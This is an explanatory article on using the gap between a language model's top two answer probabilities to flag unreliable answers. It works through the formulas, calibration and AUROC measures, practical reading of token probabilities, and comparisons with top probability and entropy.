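# Output probability margins as signals of unreliable answers from AI models

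## What the margin is and what it is meant to flag

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters rank the answers, although the user normally sees only the top one. The probability margin is the highest of these option probabilities minus the second highest. It takes little computation, and engineers use it as a warning sign of unreliable answers. When the margin is small, a system can withhold the answer or send it to a person for review.

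A usable confidence score is attractive in fields such as medicine and law. Without one, somebody has to check every output, which removes most of the benefit of automation (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*). Whether the margin is good enough to guide that checking depends on what it is meant to flag.

### From logits to margins

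At its last step the network holds a vector of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far. It multiplies h by a matrix with one row per token, and each product is a logit, the raw score of one candidate. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For K candidates with logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of candidate i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose four options, A to D, have logits 2.219, 2.104, 0.470 and 0. Their exponentials are 9.2, 8.2, 1.6 and 1.0, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.46, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.05. The model answers A. The probability margin is 0.46 − 0.41 = 0.05.

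The logit margin is the same comparison before the softmax, 2.219 − 2.104 = 0.115. Dividing one probability by the other cancels their shared denominator, so the logit margin also equals the natural logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.46/0.41) ≈ 0.115. Some researchers compute it in that form. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), for instance, the "answer-token margin" is the log-probability of the option letter the model produced minus that of the most probable other letter.

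A short formula connects the two margins:

probability margin = (p_1 + p_2) × tanh(logit margin / 2)

Here p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of the top two candidates. Unlike the logit margin, the probability margin depends on their combined probability. If the top two had probabilities of 0.092 and 0.082, with the rest spread thinly over many other candidates, the logit margin would still be 0.115 but the probability margin would drop to 0.01. A cut-off chosen for one margin therefore has no fixed equivalent on the other.

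Temperature, a setting that divides every logit before the softmax, separates the two margins further. The logarithm of the probability ratio matches the raw logit margin only when the temperature is 1. At temperature 0.5, the four logits above give A and B probabilities of about 0.545 and 0.433, and the probability margin more than doubles, to 0.112, even though the question is the same. Dividing all logits by one constant cannot change which of two answers has the larger logit margin. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, count this as a reason to prefer the logit margin when a model's probabilities are badly scaled.

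It also helps to check whether a high score means a large or a small margin. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports one minus the average top-two gap, so a high score there means a small margin.

### Instability and error

People take a small margin as a sign that the answer would change if someone asked the question slightly differently, or as a sign that the answer is wrong.

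An answer with a small margin can be unstable because a small change in the input shifts the internal vector h, which changes the logits. Option B overtakes A once the difference between their logits moves by more than 0.115 in B's favour. If the margin were 5, a shift just over 0.115 would not change the answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes stability as the size of the disturbance to h that a prediction can withstand without changing, and treats it as separate from how confident the probabilities look.

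Such a change counts as a perturbation only if it leaves the right answer the same. Rewording, typos and reordered options normally qualify. The amount of editing is a poor guide, because a long paraphrase may keep the meaning while one negation reverses it, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out. A perturbation need not change the text. In the experiments for *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), small numerical differences between graphics processors changed the selected answer when two options had nearly tied logits. The study therefore kept only examples with a probability margin of at least 0.10, which would have excluded the example above.

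An answer flips when a perturbation changes which answer the model chooses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French inputs and sorted the questions each model had first answered correctly into quarters by probability margin. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest margins had the highest rate of flips to a wrong answer, under both light and heavy editing.

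Using the margin to flag wrong answers requires a different assumption, that the model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct. If they do, an answer with probability 0.46 is wrong 54% of the time. But a model may have learned a false rule about a drug interaction and give the wrong option a probability of 0.97. The margin is then at least 0.94, and the model is likely to give the same wrong answer however the question is reworded. A model can also choose the right answer by a small margin and switch to a wrong one because of a single typo.

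If a model's answer changes from A to B while the correct answer stays the same, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The change does not show which, and a stable answer can also be wrong.

Predicting flips and predicting errors need separate tests, because success at one doesn't establish success at the other. To test whether the margin predicts flips, one runs the model on the original and perturbed questions and compares the outputs. Only the test for errors needs an answer key. The selection of questions can hide this difference. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* reports flips only among answers that were originally right, so its result doesn't show whether a small margin would have separated right answers from wrong ones.

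### The vocabulary of flagging

An answer is flagged as unreliable when its probability margin is below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, an answer with a probability of 0.46 against 0.41 for the runner-up is flagged because its margin is only 0.05. An answer with 0.60 against 0.25 has a margin of 0.35, so it passes.

Suppose this threshold flags 250 of the 1,000 answers, and 110 of the flagged answers are wrong. Coverage, the share of answers left unflagged, is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. Residual error, the share of unflagged answers that are wrong, is 90 out of 750, or 12%, compared with 20% before flagging. The threshold also withholds 140 correct answers. Heng and Soh call residual error "selective risk" and define it as the average error, counting only errors on accepted answers, divided by coverage. Neither figure means much without the other, because almost any flag can reach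 a low residual error by withholding nearly every answer.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score ranks answers without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad answer is ranked as riskier than a random good one. Suppose two wrong answers have margins of 0.05 and 0.40, and two right answers have margins of 0.30 and 0.80. The wrong answer has the smaller margin in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

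An AUROC can't be interpreted without knowing whether "bad" answers are those that are wrong or those that flipped. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a high AUROC of 0.869 for the logit margin in a Qwen model. This figure covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, and an answer counts as bad if a rewrite made it wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 answers with a top probability of 0.46 each, and 46 are right, it is calibrated at that level. A margin of 0.05 does not mean that the answer has a 5% chance of being right or wrong, so someone has to fit a mapping from margins to observed frequencies before calibration can be checked.

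Calibration can also fail under a perturbation without the probabilities showing it. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* reports results for Qwen3-14B answers with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5. Their mean confidence was near 46% on both the original and the heavily edited questions, but their accuracy was 50.91% on the originals and 33.58% on the edited ones.

A confidence score can rank answers well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every stated confidence, for example, ruins the calibration but leaves the order of the answers, and hence the AUROC, unchanged. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared more than ten confidence methods on 347,496 reasoning traces, some of them on clinical and legal questions, and found that no method led on both measures. Text-based classifiers had the best AUROC, a modest 0.672, while models that took the structure of the reasoning into account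 had the lowest calibration error, 0.148. Most of these methods used the text or internal states, so the figures don't show how well the margin itself performs.

### Three quantities called "base rate"

Discussions of flagging use "base rate" for at least three numbers. The error base rate is the share of all a model's answers in a domain, flagged or not, that are wrong (20% in the exam above). The flip rate is the share of answers that change under a given perturbation. Label frequency is how often each answer is correct, such as how often "yes" is right in a set of yes-or-no questions.

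A program that answers "yes" to every question has an error base rate of 30% on medical questions where "yes" is right 70% of the time. On legal questions where "yes" is right 30% of the time, its error base rate is 70%, entirely because the label frequency is different. Its flip rate is zero on both sets. Real models are less rigid, but any of these three numbers (error base rate, label frequency and flip rate) can still change while another stays the same. For example, a harder exam with the same mix of correct answers raises the error base rate without changing the label frequency.

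Of the three, the flip rate transfers least well across settings, because it depends on the particular perturbation as much as on the domain. Its denominator also varies. Suppose that, of the 1,000 exam answers, 60 of the 800 right ones become wrong after rewording and 40 of the 200 wrong ones change to something else. The flip rate over all answers is then 10%. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* counts only changes from right to wrong among the initially right answers, which gives 7.5%.

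Terms borrowed from statistics add to the confusion. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their data as having a "class imbalance", they mean that most of the responses are right and fewer are wrong, so the term refers to the error base rate. In a paper on a yes-or-no classifier, it would usually refer to how often each label occurs.

### Origins

Label frequency was part of the theory from the beginning. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a statistical treatment of machines that read printed characters on business documents such as cheques. These machines could reject a character instead of identifying it. In Chow's introductory example of a reject rule, the machine rejects a character whenever the second-highest output exceeds a preset fraction of the highest. Applied to probabilities, this rule is a threshold on the logit margin. With the fraction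 set at 0.8, the machine would reject a character whose top two probabilities were 0.46 and 0.41, because 0.41/0.46 is about 0.89.

Chow then derived the best possible rule, which does not use the runner-up. The system weights how well the scanned signal fits each character by how often that character occurs, which gives each candidate a probability. For any given rejection rate, rejecting a signal when its highest probability falls below a threshold produces the fewest errors. In the 1970 paper, this threshold is 1 − t, where t reflects how bad an error is compared with a rejection. With t = 0.1, the machine accepts only characters whose best candidate reaches 0.9, and at most 10% of the accepted ones are wrong. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection counts alone, without identifying any errors. These results require the true probabilities, which Chow conceded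 designers seldom know completely.

The word "margin" took on a slightly different sense in work on boosting, a method that trains many simple classifiers in succession, concentrates each on the examples that are hardest so far, and lets them vote. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, wanted to explain why such votes keep improving after they have stopped making mistakes on the training data. On a letter-recognition task, five decision trees classified every training example correctly, yet the error on new examples fell from 8.4% with five trees to 3.1% with a thousand. They defined the margin as the weight of votes for the correct label minus the largest weight for any wrong one, and found that it kept changing as trees were added. With five trees, about 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and with a hundred, none did.

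Schapire and colleagues' margin requires the answer key and is negative when the vote is wrong. If B were the correct answer in the example with 0.46 and 0.41, the same calculation on those probabilities would give −0.05, while the probability margin used for flagging gives +0.05. A deployed system has no answer key, so it can compute only the size of the gap, not its sign. They also noted that a large margin of either sign makes the outcome resistant to small changes in the voting weights, even when the vote is wrong.

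Margin sampling uses the top-two gap for active learning, in which a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next, so as to reach good accuracy with little human effort. It picks the examples whose two most probable labels are closest in probability. Researchers usually credit the method to *Active Hidden Markov Models for Information Extraction* (Scheffer, Decomain and Wrobel, 2001). A small margin marks an example as worth labelling, whether or not the program's current guess is correct.

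## Reading the margin from a model's output

To compute a margin for a multiple-choice answer, the engineer fixes the set of candidate answers, finds the token position that determines which one the model outputs, and reads the candidates' probabilities there. The engineer then decides whether to renormalise these probabilities, which means rescaling them to add up to 1, and subtracts the second-highest from the highest. Reading the wrong position or rescaling inconsistently can produce a margin that has little to do with the answer the user sees.

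### The candidates and the deciding token

On a four-option exam question, the candidates are the letters A to D. A model's vocabulary often has more than one token for the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space in front, and the engineer should add the probabilities of these tokens before comparing letters. If the system treats a refusal as a possible outcome, the candidates need to include one for refusal.

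Researchers usually read the margin at the first token of the reply, which works when the model replies with only an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this fails. The most probable first token may not be an option letter, as when a reply opens with "Sure". It may also be an option letter used as an ordinary word, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

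*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Across six models, the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in 9.0% to 51.4% of cases, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. A sample answer in the prompt could also skew the probabilities. When the sample answer was "C", the first-token probabilities of Llama 2 70B favoured C about 85% of the time on opinion questions, while its written answers were spread more evenly across the options. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a Gemma 7B model scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by its written answers. These are old models, and the larger ones in Wang and colleagues' test had fewer mismatches, so the rates may not carry over to current systems.

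The problem persists. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 15 small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on five versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, their five main models averaged 79.6% accuracy across four of the versions. The fifth asked for step-by-step reasoning, so replies began with words such as "The" or "Let", and accuracy fell to 14.2% under a scoring program that read only the first character. Searching the same replies for phrases like "the correct answer is" raised accuracy to 75.5%. Appending "Final answer:" to each reply and forcing the model to produce one of the four letters raised it to 80.8%.

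The forced letter also provides a position at which to read a margin. Whichever position the engineer picks, comparing the top-probability letter with the written answer on a few hundred replies is a useful check. When the two differ, the margin applies to a different answer from the one the model wrote.

Software usually reports the natural logarithms of the probabilities. To get the probability margin, the engineer has to exponentiate them before subtracting. Subtracting the logarithms directly gives the logit margin.

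### Renormalising over the options

At the deciding position, the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and some of it goes to tokens that are not options. If S is the total probability of all the options, then

renormalised margin = (p_1 − p_2) / S

where p_1 and p_2 are the raw probabilities of the top two options. The table gives three invented questions.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Other tokens | Raw margin | Renormalised margin |
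|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In question 2, the model gives A much more probability than the other options, but 70% of its probability is on words that might open a sentence. The raw margin therefore ranks this answer as riskier than the one to question 3, while the renormalised margin ranks it as much safer. With a threshold of 0.22, the raw margin flags questions 1 and 2, and the renormalised margin flags only question 1. Renormalising changes the order of the answers as well as the scale because S differs between questions. The logit margin is the same with or without renormalising, since S cancels when one option's probability is divided by another's.

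Karmakar and Chatterjee tested how much the choice between raw and normalised values matters for the top probability. Their raw value is the first-token probability of the predicted letter. Their normalised value divides this by the total probability of all valid letters, the same divisor as for the margin. They compared the two on all 125 combinations of five models, five benchmarks and five prompts, with 500 questions per combination. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

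Switching between raw and normalised probabilities changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The largest change was for a Mistral model on a sentiment task, where the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. Prompts with three worked examples had the largest average change, 0.247. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the normalised form for comparisons between papers and between tasks with different numbers of options. Their figures measure calibration, so they don't show which form is better at ranking wrong answers below correct ones.

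Renormalising discards S, which is useful because a low S often means that the model was about to write something other than an option, and so that the engineer is reading at the wrong position. Engineers can keep this information by logging S next to the margin.

### Answers several tokens long

If the candidates are phrases, such as diagnoses, a candidate's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) score numerical answers this way in *Oops, Wait*, so the probability of 42 is the probability of 4 times the probability of 2 after a 4.

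The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is the product raised to the power 1/L for an answer of L tokens. This can reverse the ranking of candidates. Suppose "gout" is a single token with probability 0.40, and "pseudogout" takes three tokens with probabilities 0.35, 0.98 and 0.98. Gout leads by 0.40 to 0.34 under the product, but pseudogout leads by 0.70 to 0.40 under the geometric mean.

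The later pieces of "pseudogout" are nearly certain once the first has appeared, so averaging raises the word's score. The two averages also add up to 1.10, so they can't be the probabilities of rival answers. The product suits choosing between candidates on one question because it is the model's actual probability of writing each string, although it puts long candidates at a disadvantage. Length averaging suits comparing the confidence of generated answers of different lengths across many questions. When the list of candidates is fixed, giving each phrase a letter and asking for the letter avoids the issue.

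### Free-text answers

A free-text reply has no list of options, so the engineer must first find where the answer starts. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" until they reach the first token with content. They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute an entropy score. This score predicted errors on short factual questions about as well as agreement among sampled answers did. A margin can be computed at the same position, but it has its own weakness.

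The top two tokens may begin the same answer. Asked who discovered penicillin, a model might give "Alexander" a probability of 0.48, "Fleming" 0.44 and "Howard" 0.03. The margin is only 0.04, which looks like strong doubt, but both top tokens begin an answer naming Alexander Fleming. Grouping them gives a margin of 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89.

The first-token margin can also be much larger than the margin between full answers. When a model is asked which English king did something, "Henry" might have a probability of 0.95, followed by "VII" at 0.50 and "VIII" at 0.48. The first-token margin is then at least 0.90, but the full answers have probabilities of 0.475 and 0.456, a difference of about 0.02.

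*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports an experiment on questions that models had answered wrongly. The researchers edited the models' internal state so that they would begin with the right token. The right first token then appeared in 82.7% to 92.5% of cases, but the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%. A first-token margin on free text is therefore best read as measuring doubt about how to begin the answer. Comparing whole answers requires generating several and grouping those with the same meaning.

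### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model reaches the answer token, the written reasoning usually contains the conclusion, so the token mostly repeats it. If the token's probability is 0.99, the margin is at least 0.98, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

A model often settles on its answer well before its reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks a model's confidence in its eventual answer as it reasons. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, confidence was mostly close to either its starting level or its final level. A Gemma 4 model often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that the probability of the answer tends to jump at one point instead of climbing steadily.

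Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, examined how reasoning affects confidence scores in models that answer questions about images. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when a confidence score ranks errors perfectly and 0 when it ranks them at random. On visual mathematics problems, a Qwen model that answered directly was right 63.6% of the time, and the probability of its answer had a ratio of 0.432. The version trained to reason was right 80.3% of the time, but the ratio fell to 0.011. On a harder benchmark of expert-level questions, the ratio fell less, from 0.450 to 0.357.

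To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 pieces of reasoning that mentioned the final answer, masked each mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model reached without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This suggests that much of the apparent certainty came from the model having already written the answer down. They measured the probabilities of whole answers, not top-two gaps, but the gap can barely vary when the top probability stays near 1.

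One response is to use the reasoning tokens as well. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on three sets of mathematics word problems. They computed four confidence scores by taking the arithmetic or geometric mean of the token probabilities, over either all the tokens the model wrote or the answer tokens alone. The scores use only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, not those of the runners-up.

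The arithmetic mean over all tokens had a lower calibration error than both answer-only scores in all 15 pairings of model and problem set. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the errors were 0.053 for all tokens and 0.166 for the answer tokens. Over all tokens, the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean in 11 of the 15 pairings, including all five on the hardest problems. A single improbable token lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, and Ma and colleagues suggest that an occasional improbable step is evidence of a mistake.

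Their results for Qwen3-8B-Thinking show that the saturation can be almost complete. The calibration error of its answer tokens on the three sets was 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028, exactly its error rate on each, as happens when confidence is almost 100% for every answer, right or wrong.

Averaging confidence over the reasoning can be confounded by length, though. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) sampled 16 chains of reasoning for each of 500 mathematics problems from one small model and scored each chain by its lowest average confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. The score mostly tracked chain length. Ranking chains by length alone did as well or better, and after accounting for length, the score held no information about correctness. Ma and colleagues average over the whole response and measure calibration, so the two findings don't directly conflict, but a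 whole-response average is still worth comparing with length alone.

An engineer can also prompt the model to label its answer true or false, then read the probabilities of those two words. If "True" has probability p after renormalising, the margin is |2p − 1|, and the engineer must also record which word was more probable. Ma and colleagues found that appending this question to the original reply calibrated about as well as using a fresh prompt and cut the extra token processing by 88%. The improvement over using the answer's own token probabilities depended on the model. With a fresh prompt, calibration error on GSM8K fell from 0.166 to 0.097 for Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at 0.062 for Qwen3-4B.

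Reading the margin from a direct answer, given without any reasoning, also avoids saturation. But that margin applies to the direct answer, which may differ from the one the model gives after reasoning.

### The effect of option order

Even a correctly measured certainty depends on the order in which a question lists its options. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 MMLU questions to set a threshold on the answer's token probability. They applied the threshold to another 1,000 questions to separate those the model could supposedly answer from those it could not. Then they shuffled the options, always moving the correct one, and divided the questions again.

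The overlap between the two divisions was 0.40 for Mistral 7B, 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for OLMo 2 7B, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that every question stayed on the same side. For Mistral, only 28% of the questions marked as unknown under either order were marked as unknown under both. Inserting stray spaces changed the division less, with an overlap of 0.74 for Mistral.

An overall performance figure would not have shown this. The score for how well Mistral's "unknown" marks matched its actual errors was 0.47 on the original prompts and averaged 0.47 across the altered ones. About as many marks were right as before, but they fell on different questions. Zhao and colleagues tested verdicts made by applying a threshold to the top probability, so their figures don't measure how far a margin moves. Some of the change may also come from flips.

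The engineer can reduce the effect by asking the question with the options in several orders and averaging the probability of each option's text, regardless of its letter. Suppose the first treatment on the list has a probability of 0.46 and the second 0.41, but they have 0.30 and 0.60 after swapping places. The margin is 0.05 for the first treatment in the original order and 0.30 for the second after the swap. The averages are 0.38 and 0.505, a margin of 0.125 for the second treatment. This method requires a separate query for each order, and the averaged margin may belong to a different answer from the one the original prompt produced.

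### Access to the probabilities

All of this requires token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the full distribution, and most of the measurements above come from small open-weight models. Commercial interfaces provide less. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface returned at most 20 alternatives per token on supported models, and Anthropic's interface returned no token probabilities. These limits predate the current models and can differ between models from the same provider. The documentation for the exact model and mode is the place to check whether probabilities are available, how many alternatives are returned, and whether the feature still works when the model reasons first.

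A short list of the most probable tokens can leave out an answer option. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the 200 most probable tokens and found every valid letter in the list for 84.0% of ARC-Challenge questions and 78.6% of questions on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. The missing letters had negligible probability. A list of only 20 tokens will omit options more often, but an omitted option still cannot be more probable than the least probable token listed.

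Renormalising over an incomplete list can overstate the margin. Suppose A appears with a probability of 0.04, the other three letters are absent, and the last token on the list has a probability of 0.01. Renormalising over the visible letters gives A a margin of 1. But each missing letter could have a probability of up to 0.01, so the true renormalised margin could be as low as 0.03/0.07, or about 0.43.

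### The sampled vote margin

When an interface returns only text, an engineer can ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero and count the answers. The vote margin is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer minus the share that give the second most frequent. If 12 of 20 samples say A and 5 say B, the margin is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. Free-text answers with the same meaning have to count as one.

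For a model that replies with a single letter at temperature 1, the vote margin estimates the renormalised probability margin. For a model that reasons first, the vote margin also reflects disagreement between chains of reasoning, which the final token's probabilities don't show. Six chains might end in A and four in B, each with a probability of 0.99 on its last token. Every final-token margin would be at least 0.98, but the vote margin would be 0.20. In Welch and colleagues' test on visual mathematics, the share of ten samples that agreed with the majority had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.345 without reasoning and 0.767 for the reasoning model. They used only the majority's share, which is the same whether the other four votes go to one answer or are scattered among several.

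The price is sampling error. If the model's true answer shares are s_1 and s_2 and the engineer draws N independent samples, the standard error of the vote margin is

√{ [s_1 + s_2 − (s_1 − s_2)²] / N }

With shares of 0.46 and 0.41 and ten samples, the standard error of the estimated margin is 0.29, almost six times the true margin of 0.05. A hundred samples reduce it to 0.09, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 2,170. Clear-cut questions need fewer samples. With shares of 0.95 and 0.03, ten samples give a standard error of 0.12.

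Small samples also overstate the margin on close questions, because the margin is measured from whichever answer got more votes and so can never be negative. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the true margin is 0, but the vote margin over ten samples averages about 0.25. A threshold of 0.10 would flag such a question only when the votes split 5–5, which happens about a quarter of the time. A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that gives its most common answer 74% of the time will still produce ten identical answers in a row about once in twenty attempts.

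## How the margin differs from top probability and entropy

Top probability uses one number from the model's distribution, and the margin uses two. Entropy uses all of them and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the K candidates:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one candidate has all the probability. With K candidates, it peaks at ln K when all are equally probable, so the maximum for four candidates is 1.39 nats. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, so an entropy flag marks answers above its threshold.

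Suppose a model splits its probability between two options on one question and scatters it on another:

| Score | Two-way split (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) | Scattered (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16) | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Probability margin | 0.02 | 0.33 | Two-way split |
| Logit margin | 0.04 | 1.08 | Two-way split |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.79 | 1.24 | Scattered |

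The scores differ because they measure different things. Top probability estimates how likely the chosen answer is to be right. If the model is calibrated, two answers with a top probability of 0.5 are each wrong half the time, so giving them the same score is correct when the goal is to catch errors.

The margin measures how much more probable the answer is than the next most likely one. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes it as reflecting whether the model clearly prefers its answer to the second-best one. A shift of just over 0.04 in the difference between the top two logits would change the answer in the two-way split, while a shift of 1 would not change the scattered answer. The two-way split is therefore the riskier answer for someone who wants to catch flips.

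Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the candidates. Raising e to the power of the entropy, H, gives the number of equally probable options that would have the same entropy, about 2.2 for the two-way split and 3.5 for the scattered case. If the options were diagnoses, a doctor would have more to rule out in the scattered case.

Entropy also takes more care to compute. Its maximum grows with the number of options, so *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) uses a normalised entropy to compare questions with different numbers of options. Dividing by ln K, where K is the number of options, normalises entropy but slightly changes its meaning. The same even split between two options scores 0.50 when there are four options and 0.30 when there are ten. Khanmohammadi and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the vocabulary size instead, because they measure entropy over every possible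 token. Their measure also rises when the model spreads probability across different ways to phrase its reply.

The margin depends only on the top two options, which helps when an interface returns a short list of tokens. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the provider returned five tokens per position, which was enough to measure the margin exactly for 12,344 of 12,672 samples and to give a lower bound for another 261.

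### When the scores have to agree

With two candidates, the top probability p determines everything, because the other candidate has 1 − p. For p between 0.5 and 1:

- probability margin = 2p − 1
- logit margin = ln[p / (1 − p)]
- entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

On yes-or-no questions, once the engineer has renormalised over "yes" and "no", both margins rise with the top probability p. Entropy falls, because its slope, ln[(1 − p)/p], is negative whenever p is above 0.5. All four scores therefore put answers in the same order and have the same AUROC and the same residual error at any given coverage, so there is nothing to gain from comparing them. Only the threshold values differ. For example, a probability margin of 0.10 corresponds to a top probability of 0.55, a logit margin of 0.20 and an entropy of 0.688 nats.

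With K candidates (K > 2), the top probability p_1 still limits the margin. The runner-up's probability is at most the whole remainder, 1 − p_1, and at least an equal share of it, (1 − p_1)/(K − 1). When p_1 is at least 0.5, the probability margin therefore lies between 2p_1 − 1 and p_1 − (1 − p_1)/(K − 1). With four candidates, a top probability of 0.50 allows any margin from 0 to 0.33, while 0.90 allows only 0.80 to 0.87, so the two scores can differ widely on doubtful answers but very little on confident ones.

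### Shifts and temperature

Some systems rank candidates by raw scores without turning them into probabilities. Suppose each candidate's score is b + r_i, where b is the same for every candidate in that case and r_i is specific to the candidate. The difference between the top two is

(b + r_1) − (b + r_2) = r_1 − r_2

The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, so any amount b that both scores share cancels out. The top score alone still includes b. Suppose the top two scores are 12.0 and 11.9 in one case and 7.0 and 3.0 in another. Ranking by top score rates the first case as safer, even though its margin is only 0.1, compared with 4.0 in the second.

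The softmax removes b as well. Adding b to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(b), which then cancels in the division. Therefore b does not affect top probability, the probability margin or entropy. The cancellation of b is a reason to prefer the logit margin to the raw top logit, but not to top probability.

A single temperature T applied to every question does separate the logit margin, whose ranking it cannot change, from the other scores. The probability margin also keeps its order when there are two candidates, because it then equals tanh(logit margin / 2T). With more than two, the order can change. Compare the scattered question with one whose probabilities are 0.66, 0.32, 0.01 and 0.01:

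| Score | (0.66, 0.32, 0.01, 0.01) | Scattered (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, T = 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Probability margin, T = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Logit margin, T = 1 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Logit margin, T = 0.5 | 1.45 | 2.16 |

Lowering the temperature takes probability away from the three weak candidates in the scattered case, and that case's probability margin becomes the larger of the two. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) show in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that top probability and entropy have the same weakness. Top probability depends on the gaps between the top candidate and all the others, and temperature changes how much small gaps count relative to large ones. Someone could therefore make a score look better or worse by rescaling the logits, without changing any answers. As the temperature approaches zero, the rankings by top probability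 and by entropy both converge on the ranking by logit margin.

### A study of ranked diseases

Shared shifts can be large. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 10,374 published patient records, each listing clinical findings and a confirmed diagnosis. A diagnostic system ranks the possible causes, and a confidence score determines whether the system endorses the first one or leaves the case to a specialist. The candidates are diseases or genes with match scores, rather than tokens with probabilities.

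One of the systems was Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use to rank genes. Jiang and colleagues gave it only the patients' findings, without genetic data. Among 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases (those affecting fewer than 10 people per million), its first choice was right 13.3% of the time. Among the 10% of patients with the largest top-two margins, it was right 29.0% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 17.7% to 42.7%. The top score gave no usable cut-off because so many patients tied that accuracy in the top 10% could be anywhere from 0% to 4.3%, depending on how the ties were broken.

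Jiang and colleagues also built their own ranker, which compares a patient's findings with the profiles of 8,553 diseases. Features of the patient's record, such as the number of findings, explained 92% of the variation in its raw top score. On 4,780 ultra-rare cases, the ranker's first choice was right 25.4% of the time. Accuracy was 45.8% in the 10% of cases with the highest raw top scores and 81.0% in the 10% with the largest margins.

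Entropy, computed after a softmax over all the candidates, did as well as the margin, at 81.4%. This is consistent with the algebra, since the softmax also removes the shared shift. But removing the shift was not enough by itself. Subtracting the average candidate score from the top score also cancels b exactly, and it reached only 47.9%. Comparing the top score with the scores of the few diseases close to it worked better.

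Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of such shifts on 12,741 mentions of diseases in biomedical text by adding a random offset to all candidates' scores for each mention. With no offset, the raw top score had an AUROC of 0.822, slightly above the margin's 0.796. At the largest offset, the raw score's AUROC fell to 0.531, while the margin's stayed the same. The margin therefore helps when scores shift for irrelevant reasons, but it can do slightly worse than the raw score when they don't.

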